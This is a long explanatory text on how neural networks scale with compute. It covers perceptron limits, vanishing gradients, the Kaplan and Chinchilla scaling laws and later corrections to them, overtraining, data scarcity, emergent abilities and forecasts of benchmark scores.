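A single-layer perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. It can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and a constant b, it would have to satisfy all of these:

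inputs 0 and 0: b ≤ 0

inputs 1 and 0: w<sub>1</sub> + b > 0

inputs 0 and 1: w<sub>2</sub> + b > 0

inputs 1 and 1: w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + b ≤ 0

Adding the middle two conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b > 0, but adding the top and bottom ones gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. Longer training doesn't help, and neither does putting a million perceptrons side by side, because each one would have to satisfy the same four conditions.

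A single-layer neural network can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Three artificial neurons in two layers are enough. One detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the third outputs 1 if only the first is active. A computer of the 1950s could run this network easily, but researchers lacked a good way to train the inner layer. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change to an inner weight usually has no effect on the error and doesn't show which direction is better. Backpropagation with smooth, S-shaped neurons solved this, and interest in neural networks revived.

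But backpropagation had trouble with deep networks. It works backward from the output, and at each layer it multiplies the correction by a weight and by the slope of the neuron's S-shaped curve. The slope of the usual curve is never more than 1/4. If the weights are about 1, the correction shrinks at least fourfold per layer, and after ten layers less than a millionth of it is left. The early layers then hardly learn, and adding more layers makes this worse.

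The neurons in AlexNet avoid part of the problem, because their slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs. Better starting weights take care of much of the rest. In a network of such neurons with random starting weights, the typical size of the correction changes at each layer by a factor of roughly

s × √(n/2)

where n is the number of neurons in each layer and s the typical size of a weight. With 100 neurons and weights of about 0.05, the factor is 0.35, and after 20 layers only a billionth of the correction remains. With weights of about 0.2, the correction grows a thousandfold instead. At about 0.14, it stays the same size.

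Changing the starting weights takes no extra compute. Still, bad timing partly explains this failure. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues set a record on handwritten digits, which showed that a graphics chip could train networks of several layers by ordinary backpropagation. Faster machines probably also helped people find the better settings by letting them try more. But in networks with dozens of layers, the correction shrank so fast that no likely increase in compute could have made up for it.

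### When more compute helps

A program can use more computing power to improve only if it has a way to determine which results are better. This can be a set of examples to learn from or an automatic test of success, such as the rules for winning a game. Early translation programs had neither, so researchers needed human readers to judge the output.

Better results also have to be achievable with the computing power available. In both chess and theorem proving, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the depth of the search. A chess program that stops early still has a reasonable move to play, and each extra ply of search improves that move a little, but a theorem prover that stops one step short of a proof has no usable result. Exponential growth in computing power was therefore enough for steady progress in chess but not in theorem proving.

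Much of the recent growth in compute has come from adding chips, so the gain also depends on how much of a calculation they can do at the same time. If 5 percent of the calculation has to happen in sequence, a thousand chips are less than 20 times as fast as one. LSTM networks, an older type of language model, read text one word after another, so their work is hard to divide among chips. They also gained less from scale than their successors.

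Finally, more computing power helps only if the method can keep improving with it. A short proof shows that a single-layer perceptron cannot represent some functions, however long it is trained. Go programs before 2006 had a less obvious limit, because a deeper search still relied on poor estimates of who was winning.

Meeting one condition is not enough. Early theorem provers had a perfect test of success, and ICOT's programs ran well in parallel.

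These conditions also matter for Sutton's claim about general methods. If a "general method" is just one that turned out to benefit from more compute, no failure can count against the claim. The claim becomes testable if researchers can predict which methods will benefit, for example by running a method at several small sizes and measuring how much each increase in compute improves it.

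## How scaling laws were found, corrected and used

Researchers were predicting the results of large training runs from small ones long before large language models existed. They plotted a program's error against the number of examples it had learned from, a graph known as a learning curve. If the curve has a simple shape, a few points from small runs are enough to estimate the error of large ones.

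### Learning curves before 2020

In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning from Examples*, the physicists Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) used the mathematics of large numbers of particles to work out how the error of idealised networks changes with the number of training examples. In networks whose weights and outputs vary smoothly, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Some other networks jump suddenly from poor to perfect performance. The theory also implied that the number of examples should grow in proportion to the number of weights, which is close to what experiments on language models showed thirty years later.

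*Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence* (Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, 1993) turned the idea into a practical method for identifying poor classifiers without training them on all the data. As the number of examples grows, a network's error on its training examples usually rises and its error on new examples falls, until the two converge. If both errors approach their common value at the same rate, a network with a training error of 2 percent and a test error of 6 percent is heading for 4 percent. A network heading for 3 percent is the better one to train on all the data, even if its test error is higher now.

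In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether real systems follow such curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they roughly doubled the training set at each step, over a total range of 100 to 1,000 times, and looked for the best model size each time. The error followed a power law in the amount of data, with exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35, whereas theory had mostly suggested 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.35, halving the error takes about seven times as much data, and with 0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much. Better network designs reduced the error at every amount of data but hardly changed the exponent.

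In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) varied model size and the amount of data together, on six image datasets and three text datasets. A formula with one term for model size, one for the amount of data, and a constant usually matched the measured errors to within a few percent. When fitted to small models and small datasets, it also predicted the results of larger ones. None of this work treated total computing power as the quantity to plan around.

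### Power laws in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of. They also varied the networks' shape, the length of text the models could process at once, and the number of tokens processed before each adjustment of the parameters.

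Scale mattered far more than shape. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. For each of the three inputs, the loss followed a power law as long as the other two were plentiful:

loss = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup> for parameters N

loss = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup> for tokens D

loss = (2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup> for compute C in FLOP

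In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are marked in powers of ten. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute. At 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. A thousand times the compute reduces the loss to 1.88, or about 7 equally likely tokens.

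Returns diminished steeply but predictably, and the trend for compute held over eight powers of ten. A laboratory could therefore estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it. Models that did better on the Reddit-linked pages also did better on books and Wikipedia, by about the same amount. Design still mattered, however. LSTMs, the older design, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

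The team also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between a larger model and more text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and concluded that the best model size grows as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of text as C<sup>0.27</sup>. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text. They also concluded that developers should stop training well before the model has learned all it can.

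Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas could not all hold at every scale. If the amount of text grows this slowly, the law for data eventually predicts a higher loss than the law for compute does. The contradiction appears at roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the team thought this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Developers reached that amount of compute within about two years.

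### Why the loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain any of their scaling laws, and warned that without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Researchers have since proposed several theories, which start from different assumptions.

One group of theories derives the power law from the structure of the data. These theories assume that a network learns by filling in the gaps between its examples. Halving the gaps takes twice as many examples if they lie along a line, four times as many if they fill a square, and 2<sup>d</sup> times as many in d dimensions. The error therefore falls as a power of the number of examples, with a smaller exponent when the data vary in more independent ways. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) predicted an exponent of about 4/d. They confirmed it with artificial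 tasks in which they could choose d, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. By this rule, the exponent of 0.076 for model size would mean that d is about 53 for text. Nobody can measure d for text directly, so language is a weaker test than the artificial tasks.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones that reduce its loss most often. A common skill might be closing a bracket, and a rare one continuing a particular kind of numbered list. If the frequency of skills follows a power law, the loss falls as a power law in the number of skills learned. For example, if the second most common skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, a model that knows the top 100 skills has about a tenth as much loss left to remove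 as one that knows the top 10. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with such skills, and their networks learned each one suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models is less direct, because researchers have to infer what the skills are. The theory also explains the power law in the loss only by assuming one in the frequency of skills.

The superposition theory does not need that assumption. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. It represents many more features of the text than the list has numbers, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which is called superposition. When the features point in random directions, their interference is proportional to 1/width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the loss in a small artificial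 model fell as 1/width for many different frequencies of features, as long as superposition was strong. Several families of published language models followed nearly the same rule. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width if a network keeps its proportions, so the theory predicts that the loss falls as N<sup>−1/3</sup>. In the next set of experiments, the measured exponent was about 0.34.

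These theories can all be partly right, since some describe the effect of more data and others the effect of a larger model. Researchers mostly built them to explain curves that were already known. The theories make it less surprising that loss follows a power law, but give little guidance on how far the power law continues.

### Chinchilla and the case for more text

Kaplan's advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Developers kept making their models larger but trained almost all of them on around 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, announced in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on around 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

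Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind on a larger scale. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
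2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. Small models did badly because they could not represent enough, and large ones because they saw too little text, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a formula to all the results.

The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size, and the third gave 0.46. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling with ten times the compute. Separate tests on web pages and computer code gave similar exponents.

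The formula has the same form as Rosenfeld's:

loss = E + A/N<sup>0.34</sup> + B/D<sup>0.28</sup>, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of language. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Chinchilla, so the budgets were nearly the same. The formula predicts the following losses.

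| | Parameters | Tokens | Irreducible | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little text. For Gopher, 1 percent more text would have lowered the loss about four times as much as 1 percent more parameters. The formula implies that no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, because the shortage of text alone would keep its loss at or slightly above 1.94.

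Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public text collection, and scored higher on nearly all of the other tests. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the other tests more weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on the Pile's test passages. They also acknowledged that this was a single comparison between two large models, with no tests at intermediate sizes.

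The Chinchilla result confirmed that loss falls predictably with compute, but it also showed that AI can improve without more compute. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size using almost the same compute, by allocating it better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the change from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's was equivalent to having 3.7 times the compute by 2023.

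### What misled Kaplan's team

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the learning rate explained the disagreement. The learning rate determines how far each correction moves the parameters, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team reduced it on the same long schedule in every run, so when they measured a model partway through, its learning rate was still high. This made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

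Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for little of the difference. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's method and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how the recommendation for using ten times the compute changed on one of their two text datasets.

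| Change, added to the ones above it | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size | Growth in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Kaplan's method) | 0.84 | 6.8× | 1.5× |
| count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 5.1× | 2.0× |
| shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0× | 2.5× |
| fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 3.7× | 2.7× |
| tune the settings for each size, with no decay in the learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1× | 3.2× |

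Kaplan's team made their largest error in counting parameters and compute. A language model has a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The team left both out of their counts because the graphs looked cleaner without them. This hardly matters in a large model, but one of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.6 million in the parts they left out. Small models therefore appeared to need much less compute than they did, and seemed to be the best choice when compute was limited. Because this made the estimated best model size too low for small amounts of compute, the best size appeared to grow too fast as compute increased.

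The other two errors also affected small models most. Training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team used the same warm-up for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which was more than some small models needed for their entire training. They also adjusted the parameters only once every half a million tokens, so a small model with a small budget got just a few hundred adjustments. The team knew about this second problem and corrected for it by calculation, which changed the exponent from 0.88 in their raw results to the published 0.73.

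Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They started from the Chinchilla formula, removed the parameters that Kaplan's team had not counted, and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they used Kaplan's count.

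*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still attributes the error to a different cause, Kaplan's use of models that had not finished learning. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since Hoffmann's models had not finished learning either, and Porian and colleagues obtained Hoffmann's exponent without letting the learning rate fall. However, their models were smaller than most of Hoffmann's, and they tuned their settings for 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio slightly. They checked for this and expected the effect to be small.

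The episode shows how forecasts from small experiments can mislead. Kaplan's curves were smooth and fitted the data very well, but some of their slope came from quirks of small models. Developers extrapolated the curves to models hundreds of times larger, where those quirks had disappeared.

### Errors in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's team made mistakes too. Their formula alone gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute budget, but they trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the inconsistency. They did not have the original data, so they took it from a graph in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

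The formula fitted these 240 points poorly, and Hoffmann's stated margin of error was implausibly small. The paper reported the exponent for model size to within 0.001, which would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. The published exponents were also rounded. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the formula's penalty for limited text by 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

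The corrected formula is:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2085/D<sup>0.366</sup>

The corrected fit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which removes the inconsistency and supports Hoffmann's main conclusion. But it changes Gopher's predicted loss to 2.00 and Chinchilla's to 1.97, halving the gap between them. Unlike the original fit, it also implies that a model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, though the model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

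The irreducible loss is especially uncertain. No model has reached it, so researchers can only estimate it from how the curve bends. The two fits give values of 1.69 and 1.82 although they use largely the same data, and this difference is larger than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Both values also depend on the text and how a program divides it into tokens.

Including an irreducible loss changes how steep the returns to compute look. If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the formula reduces to

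loss = E + K/C<sup>κ</sup>, where K is a constant and κ = αβ/(α + β)

Here α and β are the exponents for parameters and text. Hoffmann's values give a κ of about 0.155 and the corrected values give 0.178, compared with Kaplan's 0.05. Pearce and Song showed that most of this difference comes from Kaplan's incomplete counts, small models and omission of the constant E. Fitting Kaplan's simpler formula to simulated Chinchilla data from small models gave exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

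With the larger exponents, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes only about 50 to 90 times as much compute, or about six doublings. Lu's estimate of 16 doublings uses an exponent of 0.063, which is close to Kaplan's even though Lu's formula includes an irreducible loss. Efficiency therefore probably needs to improve less than Lu suggests. But the avoidable part was already small by 2022. Chinchilla's total loss was 1.97, and the avoidable part was about 0.16 by the corrected formula, so ten times the compute would reduce the total by only about 3 percent. The value of such a reduction depends on the abilities that come with it.

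Researchers are still improving the formula. Hoffmann's version adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited training text, while Kaplan's made the effect of each depend on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines the penalties as Kaplan did but uses exponents like Hoffmann's. On one large set of training runs, this reduced the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds, though it helped little with the furthest extrapolations. Through these corrections, the general shape of the curve has changed less than any of its constants.

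### Training small models for longer

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Each token that a trained model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. If many people will use the model, it can be cheaper overall to train a smaller one for longer, which developers call overtraining.

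The table shows how much text a smaller model would need, according to the corrected formula, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | about 100 | 1.3× |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 5.2× |
| under about 10.7 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

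The model with 35 billion parameters takes 30 percent more compute to train, but saves 70 billion operations on every token it later processes. These savings exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which would take 25 days at 100 billion tokens a day. Halving the size again is much less attractive, because the amount of training text grows eightfold.

Developers have gone far in this direction. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, so it was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio.

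Predictions are less reliable so far from the optimum. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. On a measure where 1 is a perfect prediction, Chinchilla's formula scored 0.78 on average and Kaplan's 0.50. A developer who plans to overtrain a model should therefore include overtrained models in the small experiments. The table above has the same weakness, especially in its lower rows.

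Overtraining may also make models perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After further training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Loss after pretraining therefore doesn't fully predict which model will be most useful.

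Overtraining also makes it harder to judge compute's contribution from model size or loss. A small model from 2025 can match a much larger one from 2022 partly because its developer used more compute per parameter and partly because methods and data improved.

### When text runs short

Hoffmann's recipe needs much more new text as compute grows than Kaplan's, which needed little. If the best amount of text grows as the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. By the first of Hoffmann's three methods, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Training the larger model would take 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, about 26 times as much as Grok 4 took.

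*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they heavily overtrained their models. Text does not get cheaper as fast as computation does, so it is the most obvious input for growth in compute to outrun.

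Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, and they already did so in 2022. Chinchilla's training run covered its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times on average, its main collection of web pages 1.24 times, and only about an eighth of the available computer code. But the Chinchilla scaling experiments all used less than one full pass through the data, so they do not measure the effect of repetition.

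Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the value of repeating training text in about 400 training runs, using up to 900 billion tokens and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as new text. Each further pass added less, and eventually repetition stopped helping. Four passes would extend a stock of 300 trillion tokens to the equivalent of nearly 1,200 trillion. By the square-root rule, that would support about 16 times as much compute, or roughly two years of growth at the recent pace.

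Repeating text may also change the best balance between model size and amount of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that, for one collection of text, model size should grow faster than the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.578, and attributed this to the collection's high quality. Porian and colleagues used the same collection, which has only about 30 billion tokens, and got a result much closer to Hoffmann's. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the same text several times. If so, a developer who is short of text should put more of any extra compute into a larger model.

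Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the text. The company Moonshot AI tested this for its Kimi K2 model (2025). A model trained on ten passes through the original text answered 23.8 percent of factual questions correctly, while one trained on a single pass through ten rewritten versions answered 28.9 percent correctly. The rewriting added no new facts, so it seems to have helped the model learn more from the existing ones, though it took extra compute.

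Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, asked how far compute could replace text if compute were unlimited. They trained on only 200 million tokens of text. Making the model larger and repeating the text more often eventually made the results worse, because the model memorised its examples. A penalty on large parameters about 30 times the usual strength prevented this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They extrapolated that combining these methods could reach the same loss as their standard method with about a fifth of the text.

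The experiment used 7,000 times less text than Chinchilla did and assumes unlimited compute, so the saving may be smaller in practice. Still, it shows that the supply of text does not set a fixed limit on what more compute can achieve. With the usual settings, however, the extra computation made the models worse, and it helped only after the researchers changed the method.

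## From lower prediction error to useful abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people care about what the model can do. Ten times the compute would have cut Chinchilla's loss by about 3 percent, for instance, but a developer couldn't tell from that figure whether the better model could write a program that Chinchilla couldn't.

Several steps connect a model's loss with useful work. The loss reflects the probability that the model gives to the right next token. Those probabilities determine whether it answers a question correctly, and its answers to many questions add up to a score on a benchmark, or standard test. People then use that score to guess how well the model will do a real job.

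### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p<sup>20</sup>.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a multi-step task rises from 50 to 80 percent, that is a large improvement, but the model still almost never finishes the task. A rise from 90 to 99 percent takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding.

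The same arithmetic gives the length of task a model can manage. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 percent per step, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

In real tasks, a mistake is usually less damaging because a model can sometimes go back and correct it. If a model with 90 percent success per step corrects half of its mistakes, it completes the 20-step task 36 percent of the time instead of 12 percent, with no change in its loss.

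### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP did much better.

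In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had suggested. It used 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so more compute was enough to fix what had looked like a design flaw.

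But the amount of compute at which an ability appears can change. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions helped only those with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and it worsened those with less than a tenth of that. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got the same ability from smaller models of a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. A model with a loss of ℓ per token gives the right token a probability of about e<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If an answer has n tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

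accuracy ≈ e<sup>−nℓ</sup>

The loss can fall smoothly while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply, as in the 20-step task. Researchers tested this by having GPT-3 models add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the same outputs improved smoothly with size.

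Small tests made the jumps look sharper. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will probably score zero on a hundred sums. With more test problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model's most probable choice is correct.

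Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. They noted that the improvement in loss didn't explain why scores eventually rose, or let anyone predict when.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, scored by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, which suggests that some had learned the skill and others had not.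 The average over many models or skills can therefore improve smoothly even if each model learns each skill suddenly.

The critique of scoring explains many of the published jumps, though probably not all. The jumps still matter, because a sum with four of its five digits right is useless to most people. The critique is useful for forecasting because, if a jump results from a quantity that changes smoothly, researchers can measure that quantity in small models and calculate when the useful score should rise.

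### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of this kind. For the first, the company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code.

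The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = α / C<sup>k</sup>

where C is the training compute and α and k are constants. This has the same shape as the formula for all-or-nothing answers, since the logarithm of success follows a power law. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the quantity on the left. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 percent would then go to 1, 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent over the next five tenfold increases. Anyone who looked only at the pass rates would see an ability appear from almost nothing.

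OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report, and almost as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can't predict when a larger model will first solve problems that the small ones never solve.

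### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice questions can be hard to forecast, even though the answer is usually a single letter or phrase rather than a whole program, because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent on a question with four choices. It gets the question right if it gives each wrong answer 20 percent, but wrong if it gives one of them 50 percent.

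*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how the scoring method affects the link between training compute and benchmark results, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it calculated the correlation between compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the score was the probability the model gave the right answer. That share fell to about 40 percent when the probability was measured relative to the other choices, and it fell further when answers were scored only as right or wrong.

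More compute often makes the wrong choices more probable too, and these changes don't cancel out over many questions. Continuous scores that include the wrong choices didn't restore the lost correlation. This makes it less likely that a smoother score would make abilities predictable, as three of the same researchers had hoped in the 2023 paper.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that, as loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no clear trend. Details of the test also mattered. Results on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices and somewhat different models.

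### Predicting scores directly from compute

Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The text was 75 percent web pages, 15 percent computer code and 10 percent mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and fitted a separate curve for each:

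−log(accuracy) = A / C<sup>α</sup>

The logarithm of success again follows a power law. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first corrected for guessing, so a raw score of 40 percent on four-choice questions counts as 20 percent.

They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Predicting the loss first and then converting it into a score was less accurate, with an average error of more than 4 points in a separate comparison, because the second calculation magnified errors in the first.

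These results are more compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues than they seem. Lourie's team counted a task as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation, while the formula from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple also allows an S-shaped rise. Krajewski's team also trained all their models in a consistent way and fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their formula describes how an ability improves once it has appeared, but it can be applied only when there is evidence that the ability has appeared. Training data also mattered. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, performed at chance level on code and mathematics, and increasing compute within the range they tried didn't help.

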